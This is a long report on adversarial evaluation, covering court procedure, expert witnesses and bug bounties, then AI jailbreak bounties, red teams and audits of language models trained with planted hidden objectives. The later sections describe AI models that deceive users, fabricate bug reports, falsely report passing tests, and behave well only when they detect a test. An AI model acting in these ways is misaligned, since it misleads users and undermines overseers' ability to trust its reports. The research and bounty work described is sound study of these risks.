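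Lind and colleagues saw an advantage in this bias towards the weaker party, because the first facts to come to light may be unrepresentative and neutral lawyers pass the distortion on. If the facts are representative, this bias makes the stronger party look weaker than it is. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) found a similar bias in a theoretical model. When a court can't reliably tell which side's interpretation fits the evidence better, its decisions lean towards the less likely and more extreme one. The bias disappears as evidence accumulates or the court gets better at comparing the two interpretations.

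The experiment is weak evidence about accuracy because it measured what the students bought and presented, not whether judges reached the right verdict. Both sides also bought from the same stock of true facts, so the students had no chance to look somewhere a neutral investigator would never think of, as a real opponent might.

### What the opponent already knows

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues (2000) tested whether an adversarial or an inquisitorial procedure is better at uncovering a fact that one party wants to hide. A participant refereed a dispute between "Mr. Right", who ought to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who ought to lose and knew something discrediting. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the whole presentation and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the investigation and the parties were only witnesses.

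When only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial version revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue to the fact, the result reversed. A used-car buyer who finds dried mud under the seats, for example, knows to ask the seller about floods. Without that clue, the buyer is just as motivated but knows no better than anyone else what to ask. An opponent's motive is therefore most useful when combined with some inside knowledge. Reporters investigating Wirecard likewise learned far more about its suspect partners after insiders gave them documents.

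*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) examines disputes in which the decisive fact never came out. Inquisitorial referees were more accurate in the experiment, although Shin's theory predicts that adversarial judges should do better in such disputes because they can learn from the parties' silence. Adversarial referees were more likely to split the disputed sum equally, which is safe but wrong whenever one side deserves all of it. They may have found it too hard to work out what silence implied.

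### Does cross-examination expose lies?

In cross-examination, a lawyer questions a witness the other side called. The lawyer can ask leading questions, which suggest their own answer, and can stop before the witness can explain. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He soon added a less often quoted warning that a lawyer may also "make the truth appear like falsehood".

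In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) worked out when each of these outcomes is likely. In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant search for evidence, which may be one document or two, and which they can hide but not forge. In their numerical example, the first document points to the right decision 70% of the time and the second always does. A plaintiff who finds a helpful first document and a harmful second one shows only the first. The defendant can respond with the second document if the defendant has also found it. If not, the judge doesn't know whether a second document exists.

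Cross-examination tests whether the plaintiff is hiding something. Some honest plaintiffs fail because they get confused and contradict themselves, and some dishonest ones pass. The cross-examiner wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail, honest or not, and chooses questions accordingly. The only restraint is that if nearly every plaintiff failed, a failure would no longer persuade the judge.

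Fluet and Lanzi also considered redirect examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions and may let the witness finish an explanation. They calculated the results for two kinds of test, the second of which can more easily make a witness look evasive.

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Plaintiffs hiding evidence who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | – | – | 76.8% |
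| First test, cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| First test, with redirect | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
| Second test, cross-examination only | 64.6% | 99.4% | 71.7% |
| Second test, with redirect | 18.8% | 64.9% | 76.0% |

A judge who saw all the evidence in this example would be right 85% of the time. Cross-examination alone moves the judge's accuracy further from that figure, even though it catches most of the plaintiffs who hide something. With the first test, suppose 100 plaintiffs have shown a helpful document that the defendant can't answer. By the model's figures, about 83 of them have shown everything and 17 are hiding something. Cross-examination trips up 15 of the 17, but also 36 of the 83.

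About 25 of those 36 honest plaintiffs deserve to win, because their document is right 70% of the time. Roughly half of the 51 plaintiffs who fail therefore deserve to win. A judge who rules against all 51 makes about as many mistakes as one who never heard the cross-examination, though some undeserved wins for plaintiffs have become undeserved losses. This happens because the cross-examiner makes the questions as harsh as possible while ensuring that the judge still rules against plaintiffs who fail. At that limit, a failure leaves the judge exactly undecided.

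Both sides also search less. Plaintiffs have less to gain from finding evidence if they may lose anyway, and defendants can rely on discrediting the plaintiff instead of finding the second document. In the example, the defendant's chance of finding the evidence drops from 50% to 31%.

Redirect examination forces the cross-examiner to choose questions whose effect will hold up when the witness is questioned again. Only about 12 of 100 such plaintiffs then fail, and about 8 of the 12 were hiding something. Fluet and Lanzi proved that the judge learns as much as if a neutral person had designed the questions. Whether this makes decisions more accurate overall depends on how much it discourages plaintiffs from searching. In the example, it raises accuracy slightly with the first test and lowers it slightly with the second.

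American universities have had to choose between such procedures for sexual assault hearings. Opponents of cross-examination feared it would deter people from reporting assaults, while supporters said the accused had a right to due process. Under one proposal, the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most informative ones.

In the model, the judge knows how often honest witnesses fail. Few jurors can know this, and some witnesses change their answers very easily when challenged. The psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne questioned children about an event the researchers had arranged, so they knew which answers were true. An interviewer later challenged the children's answers in the style of a defence lawyer, and many children changed true answers as well as false ones. If children change true and false answers equally often, a change is no evidence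 either way. But a jury that expects only liars to contradict themselves will mistake an honest child's changed answer for a sign of lying.

These studies weaken Wigmore's claim but don't quite refute it. Adults may hold to a true account better than children do, and a lawyer with a document that contradicts the witness can expose a lie without relying on confusion. The danger of confusing a truthful witness is greatest when the lawyer has no such evidence and must rely on questions alone.

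### Competing experts

When a case depends on science or economics, each side usually hires an expert. *Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested whether two competing experts help jurors or only confuse them. Game theory predicted that jurors would learn little from them, but in the experiments the experts told the truth often enough for jurors to make better decisions. When the experts faced a penalty for lying or the threat of verification, they were more honest and the jurors' decisions improved further.

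Competition did less for people who had trouble with the subject. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found that competing testimony alone didn't bring unsophisticated participants up to the level of sophisticated ones. This is disappointing because judges who don't understand the subject have more need of experts.

An opposing expert can also find the flaw without helping the jury to weigh the evidence better. In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera summarises research on jurors who hear an expert rely on badly designed studies. Cross-examination didn't seem to make jurors more sensitive to the flaws. Opposing experts did identify flaws when asked, but their testimony made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, not better at telling good studies from bad. Jurors seemed to conclude that experts are hired guns, or that scientists disagree about the subject.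 General scepticism makes jurors give less weight to bad studies, which reduces misses, but also to good ones, which causes false alarms.

The way lawyers choose experts makes this worse. Vanderbilt University's *Dueling witnesses* (2012) describes what the law professor Rebecca Haw calls the 99–1 problem. Suppose a lawsuit depends on whether the earth is round or flat, and 99 of 100 available experts say it is round. Each side calls one expert who agrees with it. The jury hears the best argument for each view but not how many experts reject it, so jurors may think that scientists are evenly divided, even if neither expert lies.

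Adding an opposing expert is therefore risky when the original claim is correct and well supported. If the first expert says that the earth is round, the jury would do better without hearing a second expert deny it. An opposing expert helps when the first expert is the outlier, but to tell which situation it is in, the jury would need much of the knowledge that the experts are there to provide.

### Experts who sincerely take a side

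Partisan experts may sincerely believe their side's case. The law professor Dan Simon had people investigate an accusation that a university student had cheated, according to USC Gould, the law school where he teaches. He randomly assigned each person to work for the prosecution, for the defence, or for the judge and both parties. He told them all to be fair and unbiased, and they reviewed evidence on both sides. Those working for the prosecution were still much more likely to believe the student was guilty, while those working for the defence leaned the other way. The answers of those working for the judge and both parties fell in between.

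Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) found the same tendency among professionals. They paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from the same case files, but led some to believe the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The gap was wider on a test that requires a lot of judgement than on one that relies mainly on facts such as age and past convictions.

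Murrie and colleagues assigned the experts to sides, so lawyers choosing sympathetic experts can't explain the gap in scores. In real cases lawyers do look for sympathetic experts, so opposing experts' scores probably differ more than they did in the experiment.

Sincere bias needs different remedies from bluffing. A penalty can deter someone who knows an accusation is false, but a biased expert believes the accusation and so has no reason to expect one. A cross-examiner who looks for signs of lying may find none. Keeping experts from knowing who hired them, or having them use tests that leave less room for judgement, would help more.

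Two experts with opposing biases can serve a court better than one biased expert. Suppose a fair assessor would give an offender 25 points, and the court treats anyone above 27 as dangerous. The prosecution's expert gives 28 and the defence's expert gives 22. A judge who averages the two scores gets 25, but one who hears only the prosecution's expert wrongly classifies the offender as dangerous. This correction depends on the two biases being about equal and on the judge knowing that both exist.

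Lawyers can also pass their bias on to witnesses with no stake in the outcome. In each of two experiments, about 50 witnesses watched a filmed fight, and a partisan or neutral lawyer then interviewed them. When they testified a week later, witnesses interviewed by a partisan tended to favour that lawyer's client. However, partisans with less manipulative personalities often obtained testimony that hurt their clients. The slanted testimony then influenced people who knew nothing else about the fight and had no reason to distrust a bystander.

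### When one side has the better lawyer

Two opposed parties can correct each other only if both are able to contest the case. Lind and colleagues included pairs in which one student worked for a client and the other for the court. When the evidence was evenly balanced, 60% of the facts the judge saw favoured the client. When 75% of the evidence favoured the client to begin with, the figure rose to 88%. The court's student didn't correct the skew because they presented facts on both sides, while the client's student presented only facts that favoured the client.

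The Australian judge Ray Finkelstein thinks adversarial procedure rewards lawyers for exploiting a weak opponent, and he complains that lawyers routinely discredit testimony whether or not it is true (Thomas 2023, *Which is better*).

A lawyer's skill is hard to separate from other influences on the verdict, because people with strong cases or more money may hire better lawyers. James Anderson and Paul Heaton (2012) avoided this problem by studying murder defendants in Philadelphia, where a nearly random procedure gave some defendants a public defender and others a court-appointed private lawyer. Courts convicted the public defenders' clients of murder less often, and those clients could expect to spend less time in prison. The public defenders worked in teams and had investigators, while many appointed lawyers worked alone for low fees.

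Because assignment was random, both groups should have contained about the same share of guilty people. If courts convicted more people in one group than in the other, some verdicts must have been factually wrong. The study can't show whether the better lawyers saved innocent people or helped guilty ones, because nobody knew for certain who had committed the murders. Either way, an opponent's success in court depends on resources as well as on the truth.

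Che and Severinov (2017) found in *Disclosure and Legal Advice* that knowing what to hide need not help a lawyer win. In their model, only judges and lawyers can tell how strong a case is in law, so people without lawyers sometimes hide helpful evidence or reveal harmful evidence. If advice is free and lawyers disclose exactly what helps their clients, these mistakes never change the verdict, because people without lawyers hide helpful evidence only when they would win without it and reveal harmful evidence only when they would lose anyway.

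A lawyer can change the result by building a reputation for leaving out favourable evidence that the client doesn't need. The judge then has less reason to treat the lawyer's silence as a bad sign, which protects clients who are hiding something. Che and Severinov found that this makes society worse off. However, their model covers only decisions about what to disclose. Lawyers also find witnesses, hire experts and negotiate with prosecutors, and these are more likely explanations for what happened in Philadelphia.

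### Rules that restrain the parties

Before a trial, courts let each side require the other to disclose parts of its evidence. *Discovery*, an encyclopedia article on this procedure, explains that it prevents "trial by ambush" and encourages the parties to settle or drop baseless charges. In criminal cases it also reduces the danger of convicting an innocent person. Discovery may also make adversarial procedure work better. In the experiment by Block, Parker and colleagues, that procedure worked better when the participant called Mr. Right had a clue, and a party who has seen the other side's files is in a similar position.

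Che and Severinov point out that lawyers often have a duty to disclose evidence, but client confidentiality lets them suppress some of it, particularly if neither the court nor the other side knows it exists. Requiring lawyers to disclose everything could weaken the motive to investigate, as in Xu and Suen's model.

Rules of evidence keep some material from the jury. In the *Daubert* case of 1993, the US Supreme Court set a strict standard for admitting scientific testimony. The economist Chulyoung Kim describes the lawsuits that led up to it, including those over the herbicide Agent Orange, in which hired experts offered theories, often dubious, about what caused cancer and birth defects. A judge who excludes such theories prevents false alarms that cross-examination might not prevent. But the judge then has to evaluate the science, and can mistakenly exclude sound evidence that the jury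 needed.

A court can also appoint its own expert, who has no client to favor. This largely solves the 99–1 problem, because a court that picks an expert at random has a 99% chance of getting one who says the earth is round. But a single expert can make an honest mistake, or belong to one camp in a divided field. Courts can guard against this by letting both parties question the appointed expert.

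*Adversarial Economics in Antitrust Litigation* considers reforms intended to show courts the true distribution of expert opinion in competition cases, where economists often testify about the decisive issue. A modest step would be to make each side disclose how many experts it had approached. If one side had asked 99 experts before finding a witness to testify that the earth is flat, a jury that knew this would be less likely to think the profession was split.

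## Bug bounties

Companies that offer bug bounties usually pay outside hunters only after reproducing the security flaw they report, because the companies can test the claim themselves. They repeat the hunter's steps on their own computers and see whether the program crashes or gives away private data. Juries struggle with competing experts because they can't test what the experts tell them.

### From report to payment

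A company first publishes the scope of its programme, which sets out what hunters may test and which kinds of flaw it will pay for. A hunter who finds a flaw reports it privately, so that criminals don't learn about it before the company has fixed it. The best reports include a reproducer, which is a short program or list of steps that triggers the flaw. Staff then triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, within scope and new to them. If it is, they grade its severity and pay accordingly. When several hunters report the same flaw, normally only the first gets paid. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to handle the reports and payments.

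Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has billions of installations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how seven experienced maintainers handled three or four security reports a week. They usually replied within an hour, but assessing a report could take days. They dismissed most reports quickly. Some described real bugs that didn't endanger anyone's security, and the maintainers moved these to the public bug list. For the small fraction left, they agreed on a severity with the reporter and worked out a fix.

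Payments vary widely. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, the base reward for a memory error in Google's Chrome browser is now $500, while an attack that gets through all the browser's defences can earn $250,000.

The hunter is an opposed evaluator, and the company's staff are the judge. The judge therefore works for the party under evaluation, which saves money when a report is rejected. Companies still have good reasons to be fair, since a flaw they wrongly dismiss stays in the product, and a hunter who feels cheated may sell the next one on the black market. Some flaws also have a route of appeal, because vulnerabilities receive a number in a public catalogue called CVE, and if curl refuses to number a real one, somebody else can.

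Trying to reproduce a flaw shows whether it exists, but not how severe it is, and hunters earn more for severe flaws. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. His team could quickly grade more than 90% of submissions as less than high severity. Hunters therefore still exaggerate, but mostly about severity, which still requires judgement to assess.

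### What outsiders find

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. The averages below are calculated from their totals.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | about $1,160 | about $3,000 |
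| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

Each programme cost about $190,000 a year, and Finifter and colleagues concluded that this compared well with hiring full-time security researchers. One reason is that the company pays nothing for unsuccessful searches. The hunters are not paid for that time, and few can live on the rewards. Most people who received a bounty from either programme received only one.

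Staff might have found some of the flaws themselves a month later, so these figures don't show that staff would have missed them. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that a report's value depends on whether an attacker would have discovered the flaw before the company's own experts could find and fix it.

There is better evidence that a crowd finds more flaws than any one person. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites an experiment in which 30 people reviewed the code of a small web application with seven flaws. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95% of the time.

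Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found a similar pattern in 35 programmes on HackerOne. Each hunter found a limited number of flaws in any one programme, but doubling the number of hunters was associated with about 2.1 times as many flaws in total.

The rate of discovery also fell with time, in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the programme began, so a programme in its hundredth week receives about 16% as many valid reports as in its first. Later flaws earned higher rewards, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of finding them. In Maillart and colleagues' model, a hunter's expected payoff from the kth flaw found in a single programme is proportional to k^−0.45. The expected payoff from the tenth flaw is therefore about a third of that from the first, even before counting the extra hours of searching.

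Bug hunters move on to new programmes. Each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new hunters instead of trying to keep the old ones, and drawing hunters' attention to major updates, which are likely to contain new mistakes. Paying more may not achieve much, since a study that Agyemang summarises estimated that a 10% increase in rewards brings in only 1 to 2% more valid reports.

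When a bounty programme receives few reports, that is weak evidence that the product is safe. The flaws may be running out, or the hunters may have left for a newer programme where flaws are easier to find. The company can't tell which, because it sees only the reports and not the hours people spent searching without success.

### Reports that nobody checked

A hunter can also send in a suspicion and leave the company to check it. At Bugcrowd, 34.5% of submissions to public programmes between January 2013 and June 2015 were invalid, according to Laszka and colleagues. At HackerOne the figure was 54% before the platform began to tackle the problem. The invalid submissions included spam, flaws outside the scope, and flaws that did not exist or did no harm. Few were false alarms in this report's sense, because the companies didn't accept them, and the damage was the time staff spent rejecting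 them.

Laszka and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A hunter spends time t looking for flaws, which yields D(t) suspicions, and a share Φ of these are real. The hunter can spend a further time v on checking them. If b is the bounty and W is the value of the hunter's time, then

hunter's gain = b · Φ · D(t) − W · (t + v)

A hunter who submits everything still gets paid for all the real flaws. Checking first only lowers the hunter's payoff, so the best choice is to check nothing.

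In their numerical example, a valid report is worth 10 to the company, any report costs 1 to process, and one suspicion in five is real. The company does best with a bounty of 2.07 per valid report. If hunters submit 100 unchecked suspicions, the company gets valid reports worth 200, pays 41.4 in bounties and spends 100 on processing, which leaves 58.6. If the hunters had filtered out the 80 invalid reports first, the company would have kept 138.6.

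Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies: accepting only hunters with a good record of valid reports, limiting how many reports each hunter can submit, and deducting money for each invalid report. The table shows the largest improvement in the company's net gain from each remedy in their simulations.

| Remedy | All hunters good at checking | Some hunters bad at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
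| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works best for a mixed group of hunters because each can decide how much checking is worth the effort. A minimum accuracy requirement makes hunters who are bad at checking spend too long on it or leave. If the bounty is too low, any of the remedies can drive hunters away, much as a heavy penalty discouraged honest evaluators in the earlier bluffing calculation. The percentages depend on invented values. However, HackerOne introduced the first two remedies and says its share of invalid reports fell to about 25%.

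### Invented reports and the end of curl's bounty

The hunters in this model have looked at the software, but generative AI made it possible to write a convincing report without doing so. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one such report. The function it blamed does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the AI had made up the debugging session that supposedly proved the flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes an asymmetry in effort, since anyone can easily ask a language model to find a "problem", while maintainers need much longer to deal with the result.

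Curl's maintainers could still avoid believing these reports by trying to reproduce the bugs, but someone had to do that work. According to LWN, Stenberg first required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

Curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. Over the years, the programme had paid more than $100,000 and uncovered about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to The Stack. The project also moved from HackerOne to GitHub, but regretted it and returned on 1 March, still without offering money. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg reported that submissions had "dried out substantially". He was unsure whether this was because the money had gone or because people did not yet know where to send their reports.

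### Too many real flaws

The reports soon resumed, but now most of them were good. By April, curl was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, and its team confirmed 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that many of the others identified real bugs that weren't security risks. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every report of the past few months had involved AI. The AI tools often supplied good reproducers, which had been difficult for bug hunters to create.

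Programmes that still paid had a worse year, which suggests but does not prove that removing the money drove away the bluffers. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled within three weeks in March, and that most were false or of low quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software, and said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Google has promised an update in early 2027.

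But AI models also improved a great deal during those months, and many projects told Stenberg that they too were getting more and better reports, including Firefox, which does pay bounties. Mozilla had tightened its rules in March, and its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) makes a simple, reproducible test case a condition of payment. Google had also asked for stronger proof in part of its open-source programme, according to CSO Online (2026), but that didn't save it. The programmes differed in too many ways for us to separate the effects of payment, proof requirements and better models.

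Valid reports can also overwhelm a project, and they take longer to assess than nonsense. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026, curl was receiving about ten new reports a day. On 26 October the project began handling all low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, which Stenberg accepts as unavoidable.

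Curl then asked for more, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The AI company Anthropic offers to scan important open-source software for free, and in November it sent curl 45 alleged vulnerabilities in one email. Curl's maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report got the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

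Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. Nobody was earning a bounty on these reports, so money can't explain the exaggeration. Curl had also recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. Many of the bugs occurred only with combinations of settings that no real user is likely to try.

AI has changed who finds flaws and how many are found. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, up from an average of about 21 a month in 2025, according to HEAL Security's *Mozilla Patches 423 Firefox 0-Day Vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Mozilla ran itself, found 271 of them. PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity. The model worked inside a program that could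 run code, so it could try to reproduce each suspected bug and discard those that didn't reproduce before a person saw them. The hunters that Laszka and colleagues describe had no reason to do this checking.

Mozilla's success weakens the case for paying outsiders to find flaws that an AI model can find. Mozilla now reserves the first seven days for its own automated tools, because bounty hunters had been competing with them to find the same bugs. Google has cut its standard Chrome rewards, some to a tenth of what they were, while offering more for Android attacks that AI tools are less likely to discover. It still expects to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

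Volunteer projects have less money to adapt. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies had supported since 2012, has stopped taking new submissions. About 80% of its payouts had gone to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them, and HackerOne said the balance had to change, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, lost its bounty as a result.

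### Bounties on AI models

AI companies offer bounties for flaws in their websites and apps, and some also pay people to make a model misbehave. They usually pay for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all such questions in a given area, which makes it much more useful to a criminal.

Anthropic reported the results of two such programmes in early 2025. Both tested classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers. In the first, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one.

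That version of the system also refused too many harmless questions. The bounty could not have revealed this because it paid hunters only for finding dangerous answers, which this report calls misses, so even a system that refused every question would have passed.

Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless questions and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations, which Anthropic estimated at 3,700 hours of work. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that all the participants worked. This result is more informative than an ordinary bounty that receives no reports, because Anthropic could count the failed attempts. But the two programmes differed in their systems, questions and participants, so we can't tell how much the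 reduction in refusals contributed to the successful attacks.

Later in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on dangerous topics such as biological weapons. OpenAI's participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy is sensible for dangerous material, but it means outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of how its product performed. In 2026 OpenAI added a bounty for other abuse and safety risks, such as attacks that hijack an AI agent working for a user.

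### Can a hunter reproduce deception?

Jailbreaks suit bounties because triage staff can check a report by sending the same prompt to the model and reading the answer. They still need a judge to decide whether the answer is dangerous, but they can compare it with an unprotected model's answer. Because a model's answers vary, staff may have to send the prompt several times. For reports of hijacked agents, OpenAI requires the hijack to work in at least half of the attempts.

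A rule that staff must reproduce a failure before paying for it excludes rare failures. Suppose a model deceives its user in one of every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind, and a hunter submits a genuine example. If the staff repeat the conversation 20 times, they have a 2% chance of seeing the deception again, and they would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. That rate of deception is a serious problem for a model with millions of users, but the hunter would probably not get paid.

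Some deception leaves evidence that staff can check without reproducing the model's behavior. For example, a model might write a program and report that the program passed every test when the computer's log shows that three failed. Staff can treat the log as ground truth, and the hunter doesn't have to prove that the model meant to mislead anyone. A bounty could pay for verified contradictions like this, provided that the hunter can't edit the log before submitting it.

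Other deception is harder to prove. A hunter who reports a false but convincing answer to a difficult question must also show that it is false, and if that were easy, the answer would have fooled fewer people. Unlike a software bug, a model's deception might also depend on whether anyone is checking for it. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test is dangerous because tests can miss its deception, and an attempt to reproduce the failure may miss it too, since the attempt is itself a test.

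### Paying for errors in published research

ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern run by the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues, has applied bug bounties to scientific papers since 2024. Reviewers receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper and a bonus for any errors they find, up to 2,500 francs for the most serious. The paper's authors must agree to the check. They receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones.

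Part of this work is mechanical, like reproducing a software bug: a reviewer can run the authors' code on their data and check whether it produces the published numbers. But it takes judgement to decide whether a questionnaire measures what it should, or whether a mistake undermines the conclusion. The bonus for serious errors gives the reviewer a reason to exaggerate small ones, as bug hunters do. Running code can't settle these disputes, so ERROR needs a third person to weigh the reviewer's findings against the authors' reply.

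The basic fee means that reviewers have only partly opposed incentives. Unlike bug hunters, they are paid even when a paper is sound, so they have less need to report errors. The fee also makes a clean result meaningful, because someone has examined the paper. The first paper that ERROR reported on had only minor errors.

ERROR checks a paper only if its authors agree. This rule is fair, and a thorough check is hardly possible without their data. But it makes ERROR a poor test of whether rewards expose deception, because careful researchers have the least to fear from volunteering and anyone who invented their data can decline.

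## Red teams and audits of AI models

A red team is a group that an organisation assigns to attack a plan or system to find its weak points. Armies use red teams to play the enemy in war games, and AI companies use them before releasing a model to look for ways to make it misbehave. An audit is broader: outsiders or colleagues examine a model, or a company's account of it, and report what they find.

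Unlike bug bounty hunters, who are paid for the flaws they find, most members of a red team earn the same salary whether they find ten flaws or none. If they work for the developer, a serious discovery may delay a launch that their colleagues want. If they work for an outside firm, they may, like the auditors in Gujarat, hope that their client will hire them again. The developer also often decides which findings to publish.

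Most red teams therefore act as opponents without having opposed incentives, which this report's definition of an opposed evaluator requires. Exceptions include researchers whose reputation grows with each model they break.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Psychologists have studied whether critics help when they are assigned to the role. A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against its plan, whatever that person thinks of it. Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory research on this technique in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe similar results for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to propose an alternative plan. Both techniques had produced better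 results than giving a group only an expert's recommendation.

In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues examined whether an appointed critic is as useful as a sincere one. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew held the view they argued for, one the group knew did not, and one whose beliefs the group did not know. In Nemeth's own account of such an experiment, in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), sincere and appointed dissenters used identical arguments that the researchers had prepared.

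The sincere dissenter still led people to better solutions than any of the devil's advocates. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate had mostly prompted people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a person who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

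These results are consistent with Schwenk's. He compared an appointed critic with no critic, and Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a sincere one, so a devil's advocate may well be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. However, the experiments measured how a critic affects the audience. The arguments were prepared in advance, so nobody had to search for flaws, and the results don't show whether sincere critics find more of them.

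In much AI red teaming, the red teamers' sincerity hardly matters to whoever judges their findings, because a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent works whatever its author believes. Sincerity may matter more for effort, since someone who suspects that a model is hiding something has a reason to search longer. It may also matter when the red team has only an argument to offer. Managers can easily dismiss a warning if they think the person giving it was only doing their job.

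### Team B

Sincere critics can also be badly wrong. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a group of outside experts, which became known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet military strength and intentions from the same secret files as the agency's own analysts. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, chaired the group, and the organisers deliberately chose members who already saw the Soviet threat as more serious than the CIA did.

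The CIA had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s, so the exercise had a reasonable case behind it. But Team B overcorrected. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was less than half that.

Team B looked for signs of a Soviet system that could detect American submarines without listening for them, and found no working one. It then suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed such a system without the Americans noticing. If evaluators treat a failure to find a weapon as a sign that it is hidden, no evidence can count in the other side's favour.

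An auditor testing an AI model for deception can make the same mistake. A model may behave well only because it has recognised a test, but an auditor who treats good behaviour as a sign of cunning will accuse every model. The officials who read Team B's report could not check it against the facts, and had to wait years to learn how many bombers there were.

### Audits for planted flaws

AI researchers can test an audit by planting a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when that was bad for the user, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and its training data, and all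 three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it didn't find the objective.

This result is often cited as a reason to give auditors more access. It supports this, but only weakly, because just one team lacked access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which allowed many more trials. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if another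 AI model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
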